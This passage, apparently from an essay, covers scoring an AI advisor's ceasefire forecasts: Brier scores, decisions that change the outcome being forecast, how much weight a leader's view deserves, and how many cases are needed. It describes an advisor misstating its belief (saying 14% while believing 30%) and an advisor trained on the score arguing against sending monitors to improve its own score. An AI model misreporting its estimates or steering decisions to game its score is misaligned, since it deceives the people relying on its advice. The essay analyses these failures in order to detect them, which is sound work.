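A smaller distortion would make deference look justified. Suppose the advisor believes 30% but says 14% because it expects the president to say 80%. If the right answer after his remark is 46%, the weight his view appears to warrant rises from 0.32 to 0.48. Checking the calibration of the advisor's first estimates across all cases would expose this, because the ceasefires it put at 14% would last about 30% of the time.

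### When the decision changes the outcome

Suppose the president reads the advisor's estimate that the ceasefire has a 30% chance of holding, is alarmed and sends a thousand monitors, and the ceasefire holds. The estimate gets a poor Brier score of 0.49, even though the monitors it prompted may have saved the ceasefire. If the advisor gave the two estimates suggested earlier, 45% with the monitors and 25% without, staff can avoid this problem by scoring only the 45%, since the monitors were sent.

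If the president sends monitors mainly after an encouraging call from the opposing commander, more than 45% of the ceasefires with monitors will last even if the monitors make no difference. Staff might then blame the advisor for underrating the monitors.

The advisor may also gain by influencing the choice. If its estimates are right, it can expect a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.25 if the monitors go and 0.19 if they stay at home, because its 25% forecast for staying at home is more certain. An advisor trained on that score has a reason to argue against sending them. Choosing by a lottery that gave every option some chance could remove both problems, provided that staff gave more weight to the results of the less likely options. No president would use a lottery to decide on a peace agreement, but an agency might use one for minor choices, such as which of two similar crossings to inspect.

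The president's power over events can also increase the weight his view deserves. If he works harder for the ceasefires he believes in, his optimism will predict success, and an advisor is right to move its estimate towards his. But his success in predicting those ceasefires gives the advisor no reason to trust him about one between two other countries, where he has no envoy to send.

### Few cases and many subjects

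Estimating the warranted weight takes more cases than most leaders can supply. If the president's view is typically 40 points from the advisor's and the advisor's Brier score averages about 0.20, the standard error of w* after 100 cases is about 0.11. With a measured weight of 0.15, the true value could then plausibly be anywhere from below zero to 0.37. Staff could detect gross deference fairly soon. If the advisor gave the president's view a weight of 0.60 when 0.15 was warranted, about 25 cases would be enough to show the difference. They could hardly ever detect mild deference, because telling a given weight of 0.25 from a warranted 0.15 would take about 500 cases.

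Staff can add smaller questions that resolve quickly, such as whether a certain brigade will withdraw by Friday or how many shots observers will report next week. These help check calibration and general habits, but they are a less reliable guide to major decisions. With less reputation at stake, the president may speak more candidly, and the advisor may find it easier to disagree. Staff should choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, or they will be tempted to remember only the ones that suit them.

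A leader's reliability also varies by subject. A former general's view may deserve a weight of 0.50 on troop movements and none on inflation, so an average of 0.25 would be wrong for both. But dividing 100 cases equally among four subjects doubles the chance error in each weight, from 0.11 to 0.22. The advisor can use the same compromise that Tiwari and colleagues used for markets and crowds. With 25 resolved questions about troop movements, it would move a third of the way from the leader's overall weight to the weight calculated from his record on that subject.
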